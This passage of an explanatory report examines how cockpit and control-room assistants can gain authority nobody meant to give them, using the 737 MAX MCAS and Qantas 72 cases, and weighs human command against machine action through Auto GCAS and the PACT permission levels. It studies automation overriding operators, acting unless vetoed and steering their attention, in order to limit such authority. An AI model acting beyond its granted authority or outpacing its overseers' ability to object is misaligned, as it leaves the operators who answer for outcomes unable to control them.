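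Other European tests have involved assistants with narrower jobs. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) put the SafeTeam project's assistant for unstable approaches into a simulator in Munich. They designed the exercise for airline pilots around performance measures chosen in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The JARVIS project is developing three assistants, for pilots, controllers and airport operators. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation school, describes a week of real-time sessions in March 2025 with the controllers' version, which helps resolve conflicts between aircraft. DLR (2025) leads part of the research on the cockpit version.

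There is much less evidence of this kind from industrial control rooms. The control-room experiments described earlier each covered one part of an assistant, such as the load model for the frigate or the adjustable automation in the simulated industrial process, and none gave a shift crew a complete assistant. Brand and Schulte expect their concept to transfer to power plants, but a plant would test it differently. Operators walk about and share tasks, which makes it harder to work out who is doing what. A fault may also develop over hours before anyone has to act, so the assistant would have to be useful during long quiet periods, which the Munich missions hardly contained.

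## How can an assistant gain authority that nobody meant to give it?

Most tests with crews measure whether an assistant helps, and few measure who actually makes the decisions. Normally people give a machine authority on purpose. For example, engineers specify that the assistant may answer a position report, a regulator approves this, and the crew learn about it in training. But a machine can also determine what happens without anyone having given it that authority. In that case, the pilot still formally has the final say but lacks the information, time, physical means or skill to use it.

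The best-documented cases come from airliners whose flight-control functions were conventional automation rather than assistants, with no task model and no estimate of what the pilots were doing. The cases are still relevant because any assistant that can act on an aircraft also depends on sensors, software limits and assumptions about the crew.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes the role of the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle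 between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS made the aircraft handle so much like the previous model that pilots needed no simulator training to switch to it.

Early in its development, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 of the 4.2 degrees available in the nose-down direction. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could push the stabiliser as far nose-down as it could go. Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation only up to 0.6 degrees. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would correct each one. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Under that classification, MCAS could rely on a single sensor, and Boeing did not have to analyse in detail what one faulty part could do.

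On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read 21 degrees too high. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began lowering the nose, and the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds. Doing so normally stops any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, so the movement continued for ten seconds. The captain could stop it with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but using them reset MCAS, and it could start again five seconds later.

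Later in the flight, according to the recorded timeline, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and the crew trimmed the nose back up each time. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim long enough to cancel the next activations. The force on his control column rose above 100 pounds, although the regulatory limit was 75. The recording ended about a minute after he took over.

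Less than five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. According to the accident archive BAAA, Ethiopian investigators concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, again because of a false sensor reading. The crew found these inputs harder and finally impossible to oppose, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

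Separate decisions about MCAS's limit, its sensor, the control column and the manuals together allowed a single sensor to overpower two pilots. Nothing in the Indonesian report suggests that anyone decided it should be able to. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation. The American regulator agreed.

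### Qantas Flight 72

Extra sensors do not always help, although a second one might have prevented both 737 MAX crashes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes an incident on an Airbus A330 with three units supplying flight data. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the units began sending false values.

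The flight-control computers compared the three values for angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked for a single false spike but not for several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the fault began, the computers responded to such spikes by pitching the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The sudden movement threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 on board, 12 of them seriously.

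The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once. On an A330, the stick sends a request to the computers, and for about two seconds this request had no effect. When the aircraft responded, he recovered. A second, less severe pitch-down followed within three minutes, and again the controls did not respond for at least two seconds. No rule had taken away his authority to fly the aircraft, but he could not use it while the controls were unresponsive.

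The ATSB found no other case of this design flaw changing an aircraft's flight path in more than 28 million flight hours, and the risk was within the limits for certification. That is a strong defence of the A330's design, but an assistant would enter service with far less operating experience and would act on many more kinds of data.

### False data about the operator

An assistant can also receive false information about the person it is helping. For example, if sunglasses hide a pilot's eyes, an eye tracker may produce the same data as it would for an unconscious pilot. If the assistant is allowed to take over when a pilot is incapacitated, the faulty reading could give it control of a healthy pilot's aircraft.

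The assistant may also misinterpret the pilot's attempts to correct it. Suppose a faulty altimeter reading leads the assistant to lower the landing gear during a low flight through a valley. The pilot raises the gear. The assistant's task model includes no reason for a pilot to do this just before landing, so the assistant treats it as an error and lowers the gear again. MCAS had no such model, but the effect would be similar, since another unwanted action would follow the crew's correction.

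An assistant could in principle do better than MCAS because it can compare an action with the work objective. Repeatedly lowering the nose at 5,000 feet does not fit the objective of arriving safely. But if the assistant assesses the situation using the same faulty sensor, the action may appear correct.

### Changes that nobody notices

An operator cannot correct a machine's decision without knowing that the machine is making it. After the second pitch-down on Qantas Flight 72, the captain noticed that the aircraft was no longer trimming itself and began trimming by hand. An A330's computers can respond to the pilot under different sets of rules, called "laws". The crew concluded that the aircraft was in direct law, where pilots have to trim by hand. According to the ATSB, it was in alternate law, which generally keeps automatic trim, but a sequence of computer faults had disabled automatic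 trim. The message to trim by hand appeared only in direct law, so the crew did not receive it.

Here, a task passed from the machine to the pilot without a clear announcement. An assistant can also take over a task from the pilot without clearly announcing it. Or the pilot may know that the assistant has taken over a task, but not that it will keep it.

In the earlier example with two thresholds, the assistant takes over the video from an unmanned aircraft when the pilot's load exceeds 90 per cent and returns it when his other work falls below 70 per cent. Suppose his other work stays at 75 per cent for the rest of the mission. With the video, his load would be 95 per cent, so the assistant takes it over. It never returns the video because his other work never falls below 70 per cent. If the assistant reports only vehicles, help that was meant to be temporary lets it determine what the crew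 learn from that aircraft for the rest of the mission.

### Acting unless someone objects

If an assistant acts unless the operator objects, a lack of response counts as consent, even when the operator is too busy to answer. CODA's strongest mode, in which the air traffic controller has only a veto, works this way. An assistant that has to ask for approval does not act until the operator answers.

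A veto is only useful if the operator has time to use it. Suppose an assistant announces that it will send an unmanned aircraft to another valley in 10 seconds. The helicopter's commander needs 3 seconds to finish speaking on the radio, 3 to read the message, 6 to compare it with the plan and 1 to press the veto button, for a total of 13. The aircraft turns before he can object, and the log records no veto. He could veto every announcement without reading it, but he would then block the useful actions as well.

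Designers can easily underestimate how long people need to diagnose a fault. For MCAS, Boeing followed official guidance that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. Another crew had the same fault when they flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the accident. According to KNKT, they began pulling the column within two to three seconds, which kept the aircraft under control for the moment. But it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to recognise the problem and stop MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric trim.

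A veto also becomes less reliable when it has to be repeated. If a pilot has a 95 per cent chance of correctly countering each unwanted action, and the chances are independent, he has about a 34 per cent chance of countering 21 in a row. Boeing did not account for this when it judged that repeated activations were no worse than one.

### Choosing what the operator looks at

An assistant can influence a decision without touching the controls or recommending anything. Suppose six problems need attention and the pilot has time for two. If the assistant highlights two, the pilot decides how to handle them, but the assistant has already decided that the other four will wait. The same applies to a planner that finds five possible routes and displays three.

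On the Lion Air flight, the warnings had this effect by accident. The faulty sensor triggered messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed more directly to the fault, but it did not work on this aircraft. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer spent several minutes finding and reading it. Following the runaway stabiliser checklist would have stopped MCAS. KNKT adds that the noise of the stall warning could have masked the sound of the spinning trim wheel, which would have been a clue.

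Guidance can narrow a person's attention even when it is correct. In an experiment published in 1999, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people search simulated terrain for military targets while a display pointed out some of them. These cues helped participants find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to miss an unexpected target that was more important. A pilot whose assistant has correctly pointed out a missile site may likewise be slower to notice a power line.

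The attention rule deliberately gives the assistant some of this influence. The influence becomes a form of authority once the operator has time to look only at what the assistant has selected.

### Advice that nobody checks

An operator who must approve every proposal has full authority only if he checks the proposals. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automatic aid that alerted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, about two-thirds of responses followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

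Students in a simple simulation have less training and less at stake than pilots, but experts can make the same mistake. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled many of the most experienced readers, whose accuracy was about 82 per cent when the suggestion was correct and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced were misled more often, and their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

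An operator may have good reason to skip checking any single proposal from an assistant. Suppose the assistant makes one serious mistake in every 100 proposals, and each check takes 15 seconds. The operator would have to spend 25 minutes checking, on average, to find one mistake, and has other work to do. But once skipping checks becomes a habit, the assistant is making the decisions and the operator is only approving them. This is more likely with a more reliable assistant, because the operator finds fewer mistakes that would justify the effort of checking.

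### Losing the skill to refuse

An operator who rejects an assistant's help usually has to do the task without it, which requires skill. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental parts of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The work an assistant takes over is more like these mental tasks than like moving the controls.

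In a more recent study, from medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They examined only colonoscopies performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching as carefully, which would be easier to reverse.

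An assistant can gain authority when its operator loses skill, even if nobody changes its software or permissions. In a hypothetical example, an assistant finds a safe route in 90 per cent of unusual situations, and an experienced pilot does so in 95 per cent. When they disagree, the pilot has good reason to rely on his own judgement. After two years of letting the assistant plan, his rate has fallen to 85 per cent, and he would now usually do better to defer to the assistant.

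### Responsible but not in control

A machine has formal authority when its designers and the organisation using it have stated openly that it may act, and under what conditions. The fighter system that takes over to prevent a collision with the ground has this kind of authority, and no one holds an unconscious pilot responsible for the manoeuvre. When an assistant gains authority unintentionally, the rules still name the operator as the person who decides.

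| Situation | Who may decide | Who decides in practice | Who is likely to answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter's system avoids the ground | Machine, within set limits | Machine | The designers and the air force |
| A crew approves a route after checking it | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| A crew approves a route it had no time to check | Crew | Machine | Crew |

Only the last row describes someone who answers for a decision he could not really make. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

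Safety analysis can put people in this position before the first flight. KNKT points out that the certification rules assumed crews would respond correctly to failures. The rules left human error out of the probability calculation, even though designers often relied on the crew to contain a failure. If a crew responded wrongly, the accident could look like their mistake.

Investigators disagreed about this in the Ethiopian case. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing. American and French investigators considered pilot error a critical contributing factor, though they did not dispute Boeing's role. The American agency (NTSB) also objected to the finding that crews lacked documentation about MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to all operators of the aircraft four months before the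 crash.

Both sides can be partly right, because the crew could have been able to save the aircraft without having fair control over it. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that the fault was recoverable. But an available switch does not give a crew effective control if they have to find the right diagnosis among several false warnings while the aircraft is pitching down. The documentation sent to operators after the first crash put the Ethiopian crew in a better position than the crew in that crash, but it does not show that they had enough time and strength to use what they knew.

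### Don't human colleagues do this too?

People also gain authority over one another without anyone granting it. First officers defer to captains who are wrong, so airlines have trained crews to speak up since around 1980. A senior controller can steer a junior colleague's attention, and a pilot who always lets someone else handle the radio may become worse at it.

The Lion Air flight included a poor handover between two people. KNKT found that the captain did not tell the first officer how difficult the aircraft was to control, or that he had to keep trimming the nose up. The airline's procedures did not require him to. The first officer had been busy with the checklist, and took over without knowing the most important part of the task. An assistant that gave a short summary when handing over might have done better.

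This is a good argument against comparing an assistant with a perfect human colleague, especially on unclear handovers, misplaced trust and lost skills. Adding a second person does not necessarily solve these problems either. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two people working together were as likely as one person alone to miss events that an automatic aid did not announce, and to follow its wrong instructions.

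The argument is much weaker when the machine acts directly on the controls. If a first officer pushes the control column forward, the captain can see it, shout at him and pull back with roughly equal strength. MCAS moved a different part of the aircraft, and the force needed to oppose it grew beyond what the pilots could manage. A colleague also has to answer for what he did, and Shneiderman points out that a machine cannot.

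Human mistakes also vary more. A captain with a bad habit endangers the flights he commands, and his next first officer may notice it. A flaw in an assistant's software is present in every aircraft that carries it, so two crews who have never met can run into the same one, as happened with MCAS. But a software flaw is easier to correct once found. After Qantas Flight 72, Airbus redesigned the software that had failed to filter out the false spikes, whereas an airline would have to retrain its captains one by one.

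## Who should have the last word, and how can the machine's authority be limited?

Giving the operator the last word every time is the simplest way to keep a machine from gaining unwanted authority. Researchers disagree about whether the human should always have priority, because a pilot may faint, or may misread the situation and decide badly.

### The case for human command

Charles Billings made the best-known case for human command. Billings was one of the main people behind NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents, as Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM*.

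Billings starts from the law, which makes the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and gives the pilot almost unlimited authority to ensure it. He argues that to use this authority, the pilot must be involved in the operation, which requires being informed about it. The pilot must also be able to monitor the machines, so they must behave predictably. Billings wants the machines to monitor the pilot too, so his principles allow an assistant that detects human errors.

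His strongest reason for keeping people in command is that some events are unforeseeable. In 1989, an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The crew had no procedure for this. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. A machine with the last word could have used only the responses its designers had given it.

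The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and irreplaceable despite advances in artificial intelligence. The association represents pilots, who have an interest in this conclusion, but the Sioux City accident supports its point that pilots can adapt to the unexpected.

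### The case for acting without consent

Having authority doesn't help an operator who has no time to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that safety sometimes requires a machine to act without asking. They add that it may be unwise to blame operators for failing at a task they had too little time to do, just because they formally had full authority.

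Their first example is a driver who does not brake when the car in front slows sharply. The car's computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. In both cases, it first has to recognise the danger and then recognise that the driver is not braking. A warning also has to get the driver to brake in time, so the chances of preventing a crash are

warning: P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

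automatic braking: P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised).

Suppose the computer is right 99 per cent of the time in each of the first two steps, and 80 per cent of warned drivers brake in time. Automatic braking then prevents 98 of every 100 crashes, and the warning prevents 78.

Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning in this comparison, because Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them. How much better it does depends on how often drivers respond to warnings. The computer misjudges safe situations equally often whether it warns or brakes, but needless braking can cause a collision from behind, while a false warning annoys the driver.

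Waiting longer gives the computer more data and so reduces false alarms. This suits automatic braking better than warnings, since a late warning leaves the driver less time to react.

Inagaki and Sheridan's second example is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. Here the machine would have to stop something the driver is doing. With "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. With "soft protection", the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it with more force. If the computer correctly recognises both the manoeuvre and the danger 90 per cent of the time, hard protection prevents 90 per cent of these collisions. If 70 per cent of drivers abandon the lane change when the wheel stiffens, soft protection prevents 63 per cent.

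Hard protection prevents more crashes only in situations the computer was built to recognise. If a driver swerved around a child the computer had not detected, hard protection would block the right action.

Airliners use both approaches. In normal operation, an Airbus with computerised flight controls blocks commands that would take it beyond certain limits, while a Boeing 777 resists such commands but lets a pilot exceed the limits by pulling hard enough. The Boeing 747 that dived near San Francisco reached about 5 g during the recovery, roughly twice its certified limit. A hard limit might have prevented that recovery, although computers enforcing such limits might also have prevented the dive.

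Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in a simulator readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. They suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers would probably accept a real system less readily. Inagaki and Sheridan propose letting the person take control back from the machine. This moves them closer to Billings's position, but it does not help when the person is wrong to take control back.

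### Authority that follows the role or the ability

Reiner Onken, who developed the Munich group's rules for stepping in, allows authority to depend on roles and doubts that giving the human priority is always best. Airline crews already work partly this way. If the captain collapses, the first officer takes command because the role requires it.

A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002 is good evidence for Onken's doubt. The collision-avoidance system on a Russian airliner instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, who did not have this information, told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose own system had instructed its crew to descend, and 71 people died. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with a controller. The system has priority in this role because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate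 their instructions and can update them faster than a controller can.

However, the rule gives the machine priority over the controller, while the pilots still fly the manoeuvre. People also have to assign these roles, so they keep the last word over who does what, even if they let the machine decide in a particular emergency.

Frank Flemisch, a German human-factors engineer, says that authority, ability and responsibility should match. A machine that may move the controls but can't recognise a faulty sensor has more authority than its ability justifies. There is also a mismatch when an operator has to answer for decisions made too quickly to check, because the operator's responsibility then exceeds their authority.

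This is a useful test for a design on paper, but it is harder to meet in flight because ability can change within seconds while legal responsibility usually stays the same. A fighter pilot who faints in a tight turn may be unconscious for about ten seconds and then confused for about ten more. To keep authority matched to ability, the machine would have to take control at once and return it only when the pilot can think clearly. The air force would also have to accept responsibility for what the aircraft did while the machine had control. Flemisch and his colleagues identify such transitions as a main challenge.

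### A machine that pulls up by itself

The best working example of a machine with authority to act is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in fighter aircraft. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When almost no room is left, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground.

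The pilot does not have to approve the manoeuvre but, as Defence Blog reports, can override it. In the F-16, the pilot does this with a paddle switch on the control stick. An unconscious pilot cannot press the switch, so the recovery continues.

In May 2016, a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system detected the imminent crash and rolled the aircraft upright. The trainee later met the engineers and pilots who had tested the system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

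The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved in total. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots, probably from a later count.

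The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

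These figures come from organisations that developed the system, but the saves are convincing evidence that it works, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to recover. The counts measure the system's benefits much better than its shortcomings, because they leave out needless pull-ups, correct recoveries that pilots overrode, and crashes the system failed to prevent.

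Auto GCAS is conventional automation rather than an assistant system, and its task is easier than that of most assistants. It needs the aircraft's position, its performance and a terrain map, but no estimate of the pilot's workload or intentions. It does not have to detect that the pilot has fainted, because it acts so late that hardly any pilot would deliberately have waited that long to pull up. The manoeuvre is short, and the pilot can resume the mission afterwards. The system's record supports giving a machine authority over one narrow emergency action, but it is little evidence for letting an assistant replan a mission without consent.

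Not every machine that prevents crashes needs this authority. American airliners have had to carry ground proximity warning devices since 1975, and crashes of this kind fell sharply after that, although the devices could only warn the pilots. An airliner has two pilots and usually flies farther from the ground, so someone normally has time to respond.

### When does acting unasked pay?

Dangerous moments are rare, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is accurate. In an invented example, one moment in 1,000 is dangerous. The detector catches 99 per cent of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 moments, it raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

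Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real once the alarm has gone off, *r* the chance that the operator copes with a real danger alone, *L* the loss if nobody prevents it, and *C* the cost of a needless act. Leaving the matter to the operator has an expected cost of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. If the machine acts, it prevents that loss but acts needlessly whenever the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting therefore pays when

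*p*(1 − *r*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The earlier threshold for taking over a task used a single probability that the crew would fail, whereas here uncertainty about the danger is separate from uncertainty about the operator.

With *p* = 0.09, *r* = 0.5 and *L* = 1,000, the left side is 45. If a needless act costs 10, the right side is 9.1 and the machine should act. If it costs 100, the right side is 91 and the machine should leave the matter to the operator. The break-even cost is about 50, and it changes a lot when the other numbers change.

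| Situation, with *L* = 1,000 | *p* | *r* | Acting pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.09 | 0.5 | About 50 |
| Operator is alert and skilled | 0.09 | 0.9 | About 10 |
| Operator is unconscious | 0.09 | 0 | About 99 |
| False alarms in 0.1% of safe moments | 0.50 | 0.5 | About 500 |

Even if the operator is unconscious, the machine is not justified in acting when a needless act would cause a loss of 100, because most alarms are still false. Catching every danger instead of 99 per cent would barely change *p*, since false alarms would still outnumber real ones by about ten to one. Reducing false alarms tenfold would have a much larger effect.

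Auto GCAS easily meets the condition because it acts only when an aircraft has almost no room left to recover. By then, the danger is almost certainly real and the pilot is unlikely to cope alone, so *p* is close to 1 and *r* is close to 0. An assistant that takes over a task because a pilot seems busy acts much earlier, when *p* is lower and *r* is higher.

The rule compares only two choices, but a machine can also warn the operator. Suppose a warning raises the operator's chance of coping from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected loss without a takeover then falls from 45 to 9, so taking over is no longer quite worthwhile, even when a needless takeover causes a loss of 10.

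The rule also assumes that when the danger is real, the automatic action always works and does no harm. But an automatic turn away from one aircraft could lead into another, or conflict with a turn the pilot has already begun. The rule also treats each alarm separately. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, a faulty sensor triggered the same wrong action 21 times in a few minutes. By the tenth activation, a designer could no longer reasonably assume that the danger was as likely to be real as at the first.

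Needless acts also add up. If the detector checks once a minute, a crew will get about six false alarms in ten hours. At a cost of 10 per needless act, the machine should act on all six under the rule, but the crew may switch the system off after the third. If they keep it on, they may come to rely on it, and *r* will fall. The rule would then call for even more action by the machine, although the machine helped cause the decline.

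Engineers can estimate some of these numbers from trials, but comparing *L* and *C* is partly a value judgement. A needless pull-up does little harm on a training flight, but in combat it can expose the aircraft to enemy missiles. The calculation also doesn't determine who should choose the numbers or who is responsible when a needless act hurts someone.

### Six levels of permission

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit let pilots make such choices before a flight, task by task. Taylor, Brown and Dickson describe its scheme, PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*. For each task, the pilot makes a "contract" with the computer that sets one of six levels.

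| Level | Name | What the machine may do | If the pilot does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Nothing happens |
| 1 | At call | Advise when the pilot asks | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise unasked | Nothing happens |
| 3 | In support | Advise, then act if the pilot authorises it | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Direct support | Announce an action, then carry it out unless the pilot revokes it | The machine acts |
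| 5 | Automatic | Act by itself, subject only to interruption | The machine acts |

The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where the pilot's silence starts to count as consent instead of refusal. The names of levels 1 to 4 come from the way army units support one another, so that military pilots would find the terms familiar.

A pilot can use preset levels, change them during mission planning, or adjust them in flight by voice, touch screen or buttons on the controls. The computer can also change levels, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to. For example, releasing chaff, material that confuses enemy radar, might normally be set at level 5. When less than 30 per cent of the chaff is left, the rules allow a change to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The pilot can inspect these rules on the display.

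Taylor and colleagues apply the scheme to spatial disorientation, a pilot's false sense of the aircraft's position or movement. They cite a study that linked disorientation to 20.2 per cent of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and to 60 deaths. Pilots had given only guarded support to an earlier idea for a "safety net" that would temporarily take over from an incapacitated pilot, and the idea of overriding their authority proved "hard to sell".

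In one scenario, a missile has damaged the aircraft and the pilot is studying possible routes on a display. He has not acted on several pieces of advice, and the aircraft is losing height. The computer infers that he is under stress and raises its support for flight control from level 1 to 2, prompting him to check his altitude. It also raises ground-collision avoidance from 2 to 3 and the release of flares from 3 to 4, but lowers automatic missile avoidance from 3 to 2 because the aircraft is short of fuel. The pilot can ask why the levels changed and override each change.

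For a demonstration in 2001, a Royal Air Force test pilot repeatedly flew the original scenario on which the disorientation case is based, which is evidence that a pilot could operate the scheme. Taylor and colleagues worked through the case itself mainly as a storyboard, and they expected reliable detection of disorientation only "in the near future".

They describe PACT as letting the pilot keep authority while delegating responsibility for tasks, by which they mean the work of carrying them out. The pilot may still have to answer for the result, so the contract does not by itself achieve the match Flemisch wants.

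### What each limit prevents, and what it costs

Permissions agreed before the mission prevent the machine's authority from growing unnoticed. If designers had to list every action the machine may take and how far it may go, a change like the one that let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far would require a new agreement. Designers can also exclude some tasks, as CODA's designers did with keeping aircraft apart. The drawbacks are longer preparation and less help in situations that nobody foresaw. If a mission has 40 tasks and a pilot needs 30 seconds to consider the contract for each, planning takes 20 minutes longer. Most pilots would probably accept the defaults, so the people who wrote them would in effect decide how much authority the machine has.

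Another weakness of a contract that lets the machine raise its own level is that a false reading of the pilot's state can give the machine more authority. Designers could require two independent kinds of evidence, such as signs of stress in the pilot and an unusual flight path. If each gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, both will give one together in only 0.01 per cent. But if one detects 60 per cent of real cases and the other 99 per cent, both will detect only about 59 per cent. The missed cases may be the most dangerous. Taylor and colleagues expect a pilot who is disoriented without realising it to appear normal, because the pilot feels no conflict or stress.

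A veto works only if the operator has time to use it. The commander in the earlier example needed 13 seconds to object, so the machine would have to give at least that much notice before acting without a reply. This delays every useful action by the same amount. In the Cognitive Cockpit's scenario, the computer counts down the last six seconds before a missile strikes, so a 13-second veto period is impossible. The designer has to choose between automatic action that the pilot agreed to beforehand and no action. When an action can wait, it is safer to treat silence as a refusal by default.

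Announcements prevent a task or a permission from changing hands unnoticed, but they take up the operator's attention. In the disorientation scenario, the computer announces five changes of level and tells the pilot to check his altitude and flight plan, just after it has judged him to be under stress. A single message such as "flares now automatic unless you cancel" might be enough for the change that needs a quick response, and the others could go on a list he can read later.

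An override protects the pilot from a machine that acts on false data, provided that the pilot can physically use it and that it keeps the machine from repeating the action, for example by making it wait for fresh consent. But a mistaken pilot can also override a correct recovery, which is a serious problem when the pilot is disoriented. For pilots who cannot overcome their disorientation, Taylor and colleagues propose automatic recovery at level 4, which the pilot can revoke, but these pilots may be certain that the aircraft is upright when it is rolling over. Requiring the pilot to hold down a switch would prevent accidental overrides, but it would not stop a pilot who is confident but mistaken.

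Rules for handing tasks back keep temporary help from becoming permanent. The machine's permission to do a task could expire after five minutes unless the pilot renews it, and the display could show when the task will return to the pilot. But the task might return at the busiest moment, unless the machine waits for the pilot to accept it. After a pilot has fainted, the machine could hold a safe climb and require the correct answer to a simple question before returning control. A correct answer is better evidence of recovery than movement of the stick, although having to answer delays a pilot who is already fit to fly.

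Even within these limits, a machine at level 2 can steer the pilot's attention. The Cognitive Cockpit had a separate five-step scale for how insistent a message should be, from "background" to "compelling". Designers could reserve the strongest messages for immediate danger. This would leave the pilot freer to choose what to look at, but the pilot would miss some important messages that were less insistent.

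Requiring the pilot's approval at level 3 is also a weak limit on the machine if the pilot has lost the skill to reject bad advice. An air force could preserve that skill by regularly setting some tasks to level 0 on quiet flights. Pilots would work more slowly and make some mistakes that the machine would have prevented, which is easier to accept on a training flight than in combat.

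## Can learned models do the assistant's work, and what must be proved before it is used?

Engineers built most of the assistants described so far by writing rules for each task by hand. This is expensive, and the rules leave out anything the engineers did not think of, such as a crew having to calm a panicking passenger. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples instead. Language models, the best-known kind, are trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which also lets them answer questions, summarise and follow instructions.

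### What a learned model could take over

The most obvious use of learned models is interpreting information that doesn't arrive as structured data. In the earlier example of the two valleys, a speech recogniser and a language model could have turned the radio call about fog into an entry on the map, so the planner would have treated the northern valley as closed.

Learned models could also help work out what the crew is trying to do. Honecker and Schulte's hand-written rules could recognise fewer than half of the tasks in their model. Software trained on recordings of crews might find signs nobody had written down, including in the pilots' conversation. But someone has to label the recordings first, and labels for silent mental tasks may be as hard to get as the rules were.

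Dialogue is the third use. A pilot could ask "why north?" and reply "there's fog up there" without having to find the right page on a display.

A language model can also solve operational problems directly, at least in simulation. In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun of Delft University of Technology connected language models to an air traffic simulator and let them resolve conflicts between aircraft without human help. The best version resolved 119 of 120 conflicts. The scenarios were not a random sample of real traffic, but even if they had been, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4.6 per cent. That would be far too high for a controller's job, though perhaps acceptable for suggestions that a controller checks.

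### What the designers would lose

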